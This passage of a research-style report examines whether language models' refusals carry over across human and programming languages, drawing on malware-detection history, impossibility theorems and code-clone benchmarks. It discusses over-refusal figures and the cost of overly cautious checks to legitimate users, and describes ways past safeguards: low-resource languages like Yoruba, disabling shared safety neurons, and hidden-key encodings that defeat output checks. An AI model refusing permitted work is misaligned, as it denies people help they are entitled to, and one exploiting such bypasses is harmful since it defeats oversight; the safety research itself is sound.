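Wang and colleagues give their own reason why a shared direction doesn't guarantee equal refusal. In English, the harmful and harmless prompts formed two distinct clusters, but in other languages the clusters were less distinct. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance from those in the other group. Its score is

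$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the average over all prompts is near 1 for two tight, distant groups and near 0 for two that overlap. The table combines these scores with the share of harmful prompts that each model answered.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B: separation, answered | Qwen2.5-7B: separation, answered | Gemma-2-9B: separation, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496, 1.9% | 0.389, 9.6% | 0.306, 0.4% |
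| German | 0.218, 3.5% | 0.241, 13.5% | 0.288, 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227, 11.9% | 0.196, 14.9% | 0.283, 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241, 10.0% | 0.214, 21.0% | 0.276, 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317, 82.9% | 0.288, 74.0% | 0.230, 56.6% |

All three models separated harmful from harmless prompts best in English. The lower Gemma's separation was in a language, the more harmful prompts it answered. Llama did not follow this pattern. Its separation in German was less than half of that in English, but it answered only slightly more harmful prompts. Its separation was second-best in Yoruba, where it refused harmful prompts least often by far. Wang and colleagues explain that the harmful Yoruba prompts lie very close together, which raises the separation score even though they are not far from the harmless ones.

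The silhouette score may be the wrong measure, since it uses distances in every dimension and refusal should depend mainly on position along v. The spread of s(x) in each language would be a more direct test. The team did find that the harmful prompts models answered lay between the refused ones and the harmless ones. This is consistent with the problem in the two-number example, where the direction is right but many harmful requests don't lie far enough along it.

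### Shared safety pathways

More recent work looks for the parts of a model that produce refusals in several languages. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched for neurons, the individual units within a layer, that mattered for harmful prompts but not for ordinary ones. They then selected those that English shared with another language, less than 0.3% of neurons. When they disabled these shared neurons, the rate of unsafe answers in languages other than English rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

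In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also studied connections between neurons. They compared a model's activity on 802 harmful prompts and 1,000 ordinary ones in English and nine other languages, ranging from Italian and Chinese to Swahili and Nepali. They looked for neurons in neighbouring layers that were active together mainly on harmful prompts, or that affected one another. These linked neurons make up a language's safety pathway, and the part it has in common with English is called the shared pathway. The table shows how often models gave unsafe answers in languages other than English on two multilingual test sets.

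| Test set and model | Unmodified | Random pathway disabled | Shared pathway disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench-x, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% |
| AdvBench-x, Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% |
| MultiJail, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
| MultiJail, Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |

Qwen3 evidently depends heavily on the shared pathway, and Llama does to some extent. But the method probably doesn't isolate a self-contained refusal mechanism. On AdvBench-x, disabling the shared part did more damage to Qwen3 than disabling the whole pathway that contains it, which gave a rate of 82.7%.

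Miao and colleagues next tried to strengthen refusal by fine-tuning only the parameters associated with the English pathway, under 1% of each model, on refusals in English and in translation. Llama's rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail, averaged over English and four other languages, fell from 34.9% to 4.6%, and Gemma-2-9B's fell from 12.3% to 2.3%. They also tested leaving one language at a time out of Gemma's training data. The rate of unsafe answers in the missing language still fell, from 10.1% to 3.9% on average across five languages, as expected if the languages share a refusal mechanism.

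A comparison with randomly chosen parameters makes the case for a shared concept less clear. In a test on more languages, training the selected parameters reduced Llama's unsafe answers on MultiJail from 31.9% to 5.0%, but training an equal number of random ones reduced them to 9.0%. Most of Llama's improvement therefore seems to have come from the multilingual examples rather than the choice of parameters. The choice mattered much more for Qwen3, whose rate was 8.3% with the selected parameters and 26.9% with random ones.

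If languages fully shared the concept behind refusal, training a model to refuse in English should be enough to make it refuse in all of them. Zhang and colleagues found that training on English alone reduced Llama's unsafe answers on AdvBench-x from 30.2% to 7.2% but raised Gemma's from 7.8% to 42.9%. Miao and colleagues, using a similar approach, saw Gemma's rate fall from 3.8% to 1.2%. Refusal can carry over from English, but the opposite results for Gemma show that this is unreliable.

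The team also tested over-refusal on the safe prompts of XSTest. After training, refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% for Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% for Qwen3 (from 4 to 14 of the 250 prompts). On a multilingual collection of exam questions, all three models refused less than 0.6%. This over-refusal is small compared with the large gains on harmful prompts. However, XSTest is in English, the paper mentions no translation of it, and exam questions seldom resemble harmful requests. Over-refusal of alarming but harmless requests has therefore not been measured in Swahili or Bengali, where the training changed the models most.

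The rates of unsafe answers are also less certain in those languages. GPT-4o judged the answers, and it agreed with a second AI judge on 97% of English responses but only 65% of Swahili ones.

### What the view predicts for code

On the shared-concept view, refusal should transfer wherever a model maps the new form of a request to the same internal concept. The generalization gap should be small when a user asks for a Rust program instead of a Python one, or writes the request in German instead of English. It should be larger for an encoding that the model deciphers poorly, or deciphers only after it has begun to answer.

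Models share some concepts between programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) studied two Llama-based models as they translated programs between 21 pairs of languages. In the later middle layers, the activations were closest to English words and programming keywords, regardless of the language pair. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also found shared concepts in the middle layers, as well as neurons specialized for single programming languages. But *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust and found that function definitions, which look quite different in the two languages, shared hardly any neurons in one of the two models it studied.

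Such studies deal with what code does line by line, but refusal depends on what the whole program is for. A model might represent a loop the same way in Python and Rust and still not clearly represent the purpose of a half-written file. That could explain the low refusal rates on code in RMCBench. A researcher could test this by comparing s(x) for the same request written as a description and as an unfinished program.

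PolyRefuse, AdvBench-x and MultiJail consist mostly of general harms described in prose, so applying their results to harmful code requests is an inference. There is little direct evidence. One example from Miao and colleagues is a Korean request for malicious code, which the original model began to answer and the retrained model declined.

Even a perfectly shared concept of harm would not resolve ambiguous requests, such as the one to copy a folder every night, because the same sentence produces the same h(x) whether the folder's owner or a thief sends it.

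## The view that no check on requests can catch every equivalent form

Antivirus researchers have spent more than forty years trying to detect malware variants, which look different from the original but do the same thing. A rewritten request similarly asks for the same program in other words. People who doubt that any check on requests can be complete find their best evidence in this history. They argue that even a model with a clear concept of harm would have to recognize harm in every form a request can take.

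### Signatures, meaning and behavior

Early antivirus programs relied on signatures, which are sequences of bytes (the numbers that make up a computer file) that analysts have found in a malicious program and don't expect to find in ordinary ones. The scanner raises an alarm if a file contains any signature on its list. This is fast and causes few false alarms, because a long sequence of bytes seldom turns up by accident. But analysts can only write a signature for a program they have already caught, and it may not match the next variant. *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* (2008) explains that signature matching fails when a program's form changes but its function doesn't, because it checks only the form.

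Other detectors compare what instructions do. For example, two programs that add up the prices on a shopping list, one from the top and the other from the bottom, have different bytes but reach the same total. In 2005, Christodorescu and colleagues applied this idea to malware in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*. Their detector considered the meaning of instructions when looking for malicious traits, and it caught variants without slowing the computer much. They described it as resilient to common disguises, while *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection* more cautiously says that it handles some of them. A detector of this kind still needs a description of the harmful trait, so it can miss malware that does something new.

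A third approach is to run the program in an isolated environment and record what it does. The form of the code then matters much less, but the detector can only assess actions that occur during the run. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that explores Android apps as they run. Its accuracy was about 87% to 92% for each year of apps from 2017 to 2021. Its recall, the share of malware it caught, fell to about 77% on the 2021 apps because some harmful actions happen only under conditions that never arose during the test. It also mistook some harmless apps for malware when it detected a sensitive operation without enough context.

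Even a complete record of a program's actions may not reveal their purpose. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools that detect malware on npm, a site where JavaScript programmers share code. Malicious and ordinary packages call the same operating-system functions. The same call can start a routine build in one package and give a stranger control of the computer in another. Guo and colleagues call this the gap between capability and intent. The program that copies a folder every night poses the same difficulty.

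### Cohen's argument and Rice's theorem

Each of these methods catches variants that the previous one missed. Long before most of them were developed, Fred Cohen argued in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that no method could catch everything. Cohen was writing about viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs, but the argument applies equally to a harmless behavior such as renaming a photograph.

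1. Assume that someone has written a perfect detector, D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether that program will rename a photograph.
2. Now consider a program, C, that contains a copy of D. When C runs, it first applies D to its own text.
3. C then does the opposite of what D predicted. If the answer was yes, C stops without renaming anything. If the answer was no, C renames a photograph.
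4. If D answers yes, C renames nothing, so D is wrong. If D answers no, C renames a photograph, so D is wrong again.
5. D must give one answer or the other, so it is wrong about C. This contradicts the assumption that D is perfect, and therefore no perfect detector can exist.

Cohen used similar reasoning to show that no procedure can always determine whether two versions of a program are equivalent, which rules out a perfect test for variants. The two versions could run the procedure on themselves, then behave differently if it classified them as equivalent and identically if it did not.

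Cohen argues that watching a program's behavior does not avoid the problem either. A compiler, which turns source code into a program that can run, counts as a virus under Cohen's definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether this is harmful depends on the input, so a detector would have to judge the input by its appearance, which is impossible by the first argument.

Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to program behavior in general. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

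Cohen's result rules out a test that is correct for every program. He pointed out that a scheme can be built to detect any particular virus, but a virus can then be written to evade that scheme. The practical course was to accept an imperfect test that would catch many viruses but miss some and flag some harmless programs.

### How learned detectors age

Machine learning is now a common way to build such tests. A developer collects programs, labels them as malicious or harmless, and trains a model to distinguish them, much as safety training uses some requests that a model should refuse and others that it should answer. Researchers usually report the result as an F1 score, which combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of alarms that are correct:

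$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A detector that catches all malware with no false alarms scores 1. If 80% of a detector's alarms are correct but it catches only 40% of the malware, it scores 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2, or about 0.53.

Published scores for Android malware detectors reached 0.99, but Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) found in *TESSERACT* that such scores depended a lot on how researchers ran their tests. Researchers usually mixed apps from all years and set some aside at random for testing. Malware comes in families of closely related variants, so the training set nearly always contained relatives of the malware in the test set, including some that appeared later. The team trained two well-known detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them only on apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin's F1 score fell to 0.58, from 0.91 with the usual method, and MaMaDroid's fell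 to 0.32, from 0.83.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps and four years of test data. Drebin's score dropped from 0.85 to 0.47 when the test apps were all newer than the training apps. The score of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same information about each app, dropped from 0.84 to 0.36.

A refusal test could mislead in the same way if its requests come from the same collections as a model's safety data or closely resemble that data. A high refusal rate on such a test may not carry over to requests in other forms.

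In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tracked detectors over a longer period, using more than a million Android apps, including malware from 1,380 families. They trained the detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The detector that did best at the start, a LightGBM model (which combines many small decision trees), missed 1.7% of malware from the training years, 50.5% from 2016 and 2017, and 64.1% from 2018 onwards. Over the same period, its false alarms fell from 2.7% of harmless apps to 1.3%. The detector was increasingly classifying malware as harmless, and a generalization gap in refusal would look similar. But results varied widely from year to year, so these averages can't predict a detector's performance in any one year.

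The table compares these results with figures from *Moirae* and from *AsmRAG* (2026), which presents a detector that searches known malware for code with a similar function.

| Detector | Training data | Early F1 score | Late F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android) | 2014 | 0.72 in 2015 | 0.39 in 2018 |
| DeepDrebin (Android) | 2014 | 0.69 in 2015 | 0.37 in 2018 |
| LightGBM (Android) | 2013–2014 | 0.97 in 2013–2014 | 0.47 in 2018–2025 |
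| DroidEvolver (Android) | 2011–2016 | 0.92 in 2017 | 0.60 in 2021 |
| Classifier using hand-designed features | Before mid-2023 | 0.948 in mid-2023 | 0.905 in late 2024 |
| Search for code with a similar function | Before mid-2023 | 0.968 in mid-2023 | 0.951 in late 2024 |

In the last two rows, the detector that compared function lost 1.7 points in about 18 months, while the one that used hand-designed features lost 4.3. Working closer to meaning seems to help, although both detectors held up well over this short period. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 learned detectors for Windows on programs collected five years after the training data. Detectors with expert-designed features lasted best, while most of the deep neural networks did well only right after deployment. A network that learns its own features may settle on ones that don't last. Xue and colleagues found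 something similar in safety training.

Time alone may matter less than the arrival of new kinds of malware. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on a year of files and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. The area under its precision-recall curve, for which 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on the whole test set, 0.899 on malware from 75 families absent from its training data, and 0.572 on a separate set of 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. These scores aren't strictly comparable, because malware made up half of the files in the first test but only about 1% and 2% in the other two, and high precision is harder to achieve when malware is rare. Still, Joyce and colleagues concluded that the detector coped well with new versions of known families and less well with new families.

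Sometimes a few examples of a new family are enough to detect its other variants. *Phantomware* (2026) trained a detector on five samples from one family and about 44,500 from others, and repeated this for 57 families. The detector caught all ten test variants in 34 families and missed one to nine in each of the other 23.

Detectors can also perform worse when nobody is disguising anything. The performance of one learned detector in the npm study fell from 87.15% to 39.49% between 2021 and 2023. Guo and colleagues found that malware had become simpler over this period, until statistical features could no longer distinguish it from ordinary packages. A harmful code request written as a short, plain description could be hard to recognize for the same reason.

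### From programs to requests

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues applied the impossibility results to language models. They use "semantic censorship" for any check that allows or blocks a text based on its meaning rather than on particular words. Users can give a model programs and receive programs in return. Rice's theorem implies that no check could reliably judge all of these programs by their behavior, whether it examined the requests or the answers.

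Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. They therefore offer a second argument, about checks on answers of limited length. Suppose two friends have agreed that a shopping list with eggs at the top means "meet me at nine". A stranger reading the list has no way to know this. In principle, any text could carry any message to a reader who has the right key. If a check must block every text that could carry a forbidden message, and it has no information about which keys readers have, it must either block everything or allow everything.

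This conclusion assumes that the model can apply any such scheme correctly. It also depends on a standard that prohibits any text with a possible hidden meaning, which is so strict that a newspaper would fail it. The result doesn't cover a check that examines the request and the answer together, although Glukhov and colleagues expect undecidable programs to be a problem for such a check. They didn't consider methods that read a model's internal activations, and they doubted that anyone could guarantee that those methods are reliable.

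*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies filters that examine requests before they reach a model. It proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful requests from innocent ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are cryptographic problems that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation, so a model may have time to solve one that a faster filter cannot. The paper notes that the model in its proof may behave in contrived ways. The theorem covers only filters much faster than the model, so it leaves open whether the model itself could recognize the harm.

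Malware works as long as a computer can run it, even if no detector understands it, but a request for code works only if the model understands it well enough to write the program, and the same model can decide whether to refuse. The comparison with malware detection is therefore more convincing for a small, separate filter than for a model's own refusals. Even so, a model may use its understanding only for the programming task, or may not understand the request until it has begun to answer.

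### What impossibility leaves open

Cohen's impossibility proof shows that every detector misjudges at least one program, but not how often a detector will fail. A detector that misjudged one program in a billion would be consistent with the proof. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that the aim should be methods that work well in practice.

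How well these checks work depends largely on what people send. In the npm study, 80.3% of malicious packages used no evasion techniques, and the best tool reached an F1 score of 95.98%. In *EMBER2024*, the 75 new families supplied less than 1% of the malware in the 12-week test, so the detector's difficulty with them barely affected its overall score. But Guo and colleagues attribute the lack of evasion in npm packages to the absence of a mandatory scan before publication, which left attackers little need for disguise. Failure rates could rise once a check gives people a reason to get around it. For the same reason, a refusal rate measured on ordinary wording may not predict how often a model refuses disguised requests.

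Rice's theorem also allows checks that make only one kind of mistake. A cautious checker might approve a program only after proving that it never renames a photograph, for instance because the program contains no instruction that can change a file. This checker would never approve a photo renamer, but it would reject many harmless programs that it couldn't analyze. A language model could similarly decline any request that it can't interpret, and its generalization gap for unfamiliar forms would be zero or even negative. But it would also turn away people with harmless requests, especially those who write in a language the model knows poorly. Glukhov and colleagues discuss an extreme version that allows only inputs and outputs approved in advance, and they accept that it would make the model less useful.

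A check that is less cautious than this can still raise many false alarms. Kan and colleagues made Drebin more likely to flag apps as malicious by training it on a set that was 95% malware instead of about 10%. Its average recall over the four test years rose from 0.39 to 0.75, and the number of malicious apps it missed fell from 13,251 to 5,878. But its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891, about six more for each additional malicious app it caught.

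False alarms matter even more when harm is rare. The detector from Joyce and colleagues caught 94.48% of malware at a setting that flagged 1% of harmless files. If a check on coding requests did equally well, and 1,000 out of a million requests were harmful, it would stop about 945 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. Many of these mistakes would probably affect defenders, whose requests most resemble the harmful ones.

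### Checks on outputs, accounts and users

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where people have long had to manage problems they can't solve completely. They recommend access controls and user monitoring, which use information that a single request doesn't contain.

A check on outputs examines the code the model has written, so the language of the request matters less. A photo renamer in Python looks much the same whether the user asked for it in English or in Hausa. The check can still misjudge the program's purpose, but context seems to help a great deal. Guo and colleagues compared two tools that used the same language model. One, which they had rebuilt from a published description, asked the model to judge a package's code on its own. The other first retrieved information about known malware and asked whether the code's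 behavior matched the package's stated purpose. The second tool's recall was 49 points higher.

Glukhov and colleagues argue that a check limited to one exchange may miss a harmful request that is split into parts, each acceptable by itself. A company that keeps records can look for a pattern across an account's requests over time and close the account, even if the model answered every request.

Verifying users adds information about who is asking. Anyone can claim that their work is authorized, as some students in the cyber defense competition did, but a company that has checked a user's identity and employer has better evidence.

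Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes of this kind. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to expand its scheme, which then had one level of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, lists three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
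|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, checking vulnerabilities | Authorized attacks on an organization's systems to test them, and building tools for this | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

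Everyone can use Anthropic's generally available models to review code for security flaws and fix known problems. An earlier October version of the page warned that safety classifiers might interrupt other work, including malware analysis, and advised professionals to apply if the classifiers blocked their work. Individual applicants need government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations provide their registration details and describe their security work, and those seeking Red Team Access must also show evidence such as professional certifications or a record of past testing.

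Approval relaxes the safeguards without removing them. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits activities such as extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and the mass destruction of data, as well as any request with stated malicious intent. Approved users may still have requests refused for work that their tier allows. Anthropic generally requires data retention to monitor for misuse, but exempts some organizations. It also requires multi-factor authentication, which makes it harder for someone else to use an approved account.

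OpenAI says its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is meant to reduce friction for defenders while preventing prohibited behavior, which includes creating or deploying malware, stealing data, and destructive or unauthorized testing. Its usual policies still apply to approved users. In April 2026, the company expanded the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the new model was less likely to refuse legitimate security tasks. OpenAI also gave government testing institutes in the United States and Britain access to the model to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

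Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who can use their most sensitive abilities. Verification should reduce over-refusal for defenders who apply and qualify. It does less for a student or small charity with a legitimate question who never applies, since the model must still judge their requests from the text. It offers no protection when someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, where no company checks identities or monitors accounts.

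## When two programs count as the same

The three views differ on what makes two requests the same. On the wording view, a model treats requests as the same if they use similar words. On the shared-concept view, a model treats them as the same if it represents their meaning in the same way. The case against complete checks uses the broadest standard, under which two requests are the same if they ask for programs that behave identically, however the requests look.

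Programmers often copy code, and if the original has a fault, someone has to find and repair every copy. Software engineers call these copies code clones and sort them into four types by how much of the original they keep.

### Four types of code clone

This Python function adds the even numbers in a list. Given 3, 4, 7 and 10, it returns 14. The percent sign gives the remainder after division, so `n % 2 == 0` is true when n is even.

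```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, set out the usual definitions. A Type 1 clone differs only in spacing, layout and comments:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0    # start from zero

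    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 == 0: total += n
    return total
```

A Type 2 clone may also have different names and different fixed values:

```python
def f(xs):
    s = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            s += x
    return s
```

This version does the same job as the original, but the definition doesn't require that. If the programmer also changes `x % 2` to `x % 3`, the function adds multiples of three and is still a Type 2 clone.

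A Type 3 clone is an edited copy, with statements added, changed or removed. This one skips the odd numbers instead of selecting the even ones:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n % 2 != 0:
            continue
        total += n
    return total
```

A Type 4 clone does the same job with different code. The next function multiplies each even number by 1 and each odd number by 0, then adds the results:

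```python
def add_up(values):
    return sum(v * (1 - v % 2) for v in values)
```

This version matches the original for every list of whole numbers. But if the list contains 2.5, the original ignores that number and this version adds 1.25. So whether two programs have the same function can depend on which inputs they are meant to handle.

The four types don't say where to put a copy in a second programming language. In this Java version, much of the punctuation and some of the keywords are different, but the names and the arrangement of the steps survive:

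```java
static int sumEven(int[] numbers) {
    int total = 0;
    for (int n : numbers) {
        if (n % 2 == 0) {
            total += n;
        }
    }
    return total;
}
```

Even a translation this close isn't perfectly equivalent. Python's integers have no maximum size, but Java's `int` can't hold a number above 2,147,483,647, so a larger total comes out wrong in Java.

Researchers also disagree about the boundaries between types. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out that no definition limits how many edits a Type 3 clone can have before it becomes Type 4. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) avoids this problem by classifying what changed as cosmetic, stylistic or algorithmic. A difference is stylistic if a mechanical rewrite could turn one version into the other, and algorithmic if the program performs different operations. By that test, the Type 3 example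 above differs from the original in style and the Type 4 example differs in algorithm.

### What clone detectors compare

Token-based detectors treat code as a sequence of names, numbers and symbols, and usually replace every name with the same placeholder. Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection*, used a measure of this kind to sort pairs of programs by similarity. If d(A, B) is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn program A into program B, their similarity is

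$$\frac{\max(|A|,|B|) - d(A,B)}{\max(|A|,|B|)}$$

where |A| and |B| are the numbers of tokens in the two programs. The table applies the formula to the Python examples, ignoring comments and line breaks. The original has 26 tokens.

| Version | Tokens | Edits from the original | Similarity | Adds the even numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 26 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Type 2, new names | 26 | 0 | 1.00 | Yes |
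| Type 2, new names and 2 changed to 3 | 26 | 1 | 0.96 | No |
| Type 3 | 27 | 2 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Type 4 | 23 | 14 | 0.46 | Yes |

The only function that does a different job has a higher similarity score than two that do the right one. A token-based detector could exclude it by requiring a similarity of 0.97, but would then also miss the Type 3 and Type 4 clones.

Tree-based detectors first build a tree showing how the parts of a program are nested. In the original, the loop contains a condition and the condition contains the addition. In the Type 3 version, the addition comes after the condition, so the trees are similar but not identical.

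Graph-based detectors record which steps depend on which values and decisions. In both these versions, the addition depends on the current number, the running total and a test for evenness, so their graphs are more alike than their trees. The Type 4 version doesn't test for evenness, so a graph-based detector could easily miss it.

Learned detectors train on pairs of programs that people have labelled as clones or non-clones. Many turn each program into an embedding and compare the embeddings. CodeBERT works from the text, ASTNN works from pieces of the syntax tree, and CodeGrid analyzes a grid of tokens as an image. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026), some of these models map several programming languages into one shared space. The shared-concept view supposes that a language model does something similar with requests.

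| Detector | What it compares | Clones it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Token-based | Sequences of words and symbols | Types 1 and 2, and Type 3 with few edits |
| Tree-based | How statements and expressions are nested | Types 1 and 2, and many of Type 3 |
| Graph-based | How steps depend on values and decisions | Types 1 to 3, including reordered code, and some of Type 4 |
| Learned | Features of text, trees, dependencies or layout | All four types in principle, depending on the training data |

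Rice's theorem implies that no detector can find every Type 4 clone. Yet for years researchers reported nearly perfect scores for learned detectors on these clones, mostly using a single test set.

### BigCloneBench and its labels

BigCloneBench is a collection of Java methods (named blocks of code, like the functions above) from 25,000 open-source projects. Its creators chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched the projects for methods that might perform them. Human judges then decided whether each method performed the task. A single judge decided 88% of the cases. A method could pass even if the task was only a small part of what it did.

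Software then labelled two methods as clones whenever both had passed for the same task. For copying a file, 3,084 methods and six model examples produced 4,772,505 pairs. The whole collection has about 8.9 million clone pairs, and nobody checked the pairs themselves. About 95% of them fall into the category with the least similar text, which researchers have used to test detection of Type 4 clones.

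Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul examined 406 pairs from this category and asked whether both methods had the same main purpose. They agreed that only 27 did. When the sample is weighted to represent the whole category, about 93.9% of the labels were wrong by their standard. One method counted as copying a file because it uploaded a file to a server. Two others counted as transposing a matrix (swapping its rows and columns), although one computed distances between points and the other generated a random graph.

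The 93.9% estimate requires clones to have the same main purpose, and a looser definition would lower it. The two reviewers initially disagreed about 42 of the 406 pairs, but even if all 42 were true clones, the estimate would be 84.4%. The labels for Types 1 to 3 are not in dispute.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimate that these labels could affect results in 128 of 179 papers that used BigCloneBench. They call this a misuse of the data because its creators intended it for measuring how many known clones a detector finds. The researchers' choice is partly understandable, since *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) described BigCloneBench as a set of manually validated clones for testing both syntactic and semantic tools.

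High scores on such data are weak evidence that a detector understands function. Non-clones make up only about 3% of the labelled pairs, so a detector that called every pair a clone would get an F1 score of 0.98. *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) also describes an experiment in which the semantic clone pairs typically used the same names and the other pairs did not. A detector could therefore do well by matching names, just as a model could refuse harmful requests by matching alarming words.

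### Functions absent from training

The usual split of BigCloneBench puts examples of the same tasks in both the training and test sets. Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*, removed this overlap. They chose 23 tasks with 200 pairs each, trained three detectors on 22 tasks, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for every task. They also trained the detectors on all 23 tasks and tested them on a separate collection of Stack Overflow answers.

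| Detector | F1, tasks seen in training | F1, one task left out | F1, Stack Overflow | Accuracy, Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 | 65.7 | 49.8% |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 | 65.2 | 48.7% |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 51.0% |

The average drop was 31 points, including a third test in which the team trained on Stack Overflow and tested on BigCloneBench. That average understates the failure, because on the Stack Overflow pairs none of the three detectors did noticeably better than one that called every pair a clone. Half of those pairs were clones, so such a detector would have an F1 score of 66.7 and an accuracy of 50%.

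The training method accounted for part of the problem. Retraining CodeBERT to place clones close together and other pairs far apart raised its F1 score on Stack Overflow from 65.7 to 84.1. The same change raised CodeGrid's score only from 63.8 to 64.4.

Three general-purpose language models lost only 2 to 5 points on unseen tasks, but their test was easier. Kitsios and colleagues gave each model one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples, and counted a task as unseen if the examples came from a different task. The models' pretraining data probably included code for most of these tasks. The models also scored low to begin with (F1 of 63 to 70), perhaps partly because of the faulty BigCloneBench labels. Zhu and colleagues found that o3-mini, an OpenAI model, reached an F1 of 94.3 on pairs from CodeNet, a collection of programming-contest solutions, but all five models they tested did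 much worse on pairs from BigCloneBench.

### Language models as judges of equivalence

Contest solutions and automatic rewrites provide more reliable labels. In *EquiBench*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked 17 language models whether the two programs in each of 2,400 pairs were equivalent. Half the pairs were, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Difference between equivalent programs | Average of 17 models | o3-mini |
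|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables (Python) | 76.4% | 88.2% |
| Independently written solutions (Python) | 67.3% | 84.2% |
| Independently written and renamed (Python) | 67.0% | 83.2% |
| Heavily optimized machine instructions | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| Restructured code for graphics chips | 52.4% | 59.0% |
| Unused code removed (C) | 47.9% | 68.8% |

In the first three rows, models did best when the changes left a program's structure intact. They did much worse on restructured graphics code, where o3-mini recognized only 27.5% of the equivalent pairs. In the last row, models did no better than chance on average, even though removing unused code leaves most of the text unchanged. These programs were long, averaging 541 lines, and the answer could depend on whether a particular line ever ran.

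*Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) separates the effect of the programming language from the effect of differences in the code, using contest solutions that different people wrote in C++, Java and Python. The best of the nine models tested, o4-mini, recognized 82.3% of equivalent pairs within a language and 82.7% across languages. It correctly identified 88.3% of non-equivalent pairs within a language and 90.5% across languages.

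Changing the language made no real difference when different people had written the two programs. Differences in the code itself mattered more. On the EquiBench pairs, o4-mini was right 91% of the time when only the variable names differed, and 82% when the solutions were independent. It scored 97% on the short, lightly altered functions from *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024). Sun and colleagues didn't test direct translations like the Java version of `sum_even`, which should be easier to judge than independent solutions.

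*Investigating the Efficacy of Large Language Models for Code Clone Detection* (2024) found that ChatGPT detected clones almost equally well in pairs of Java programs and in pairs that mixed Java and Ruby. *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) and *The Struggles of LLMs in Cross-Lingual Code Clone Detection* (Moumoula, Kaboré and colleagues, 2024) both found that language models did worse at this task than models built to produce embeddings of code. These comparisons between kinds of model don't show how much worse any one model does when the two programs are in different languages.

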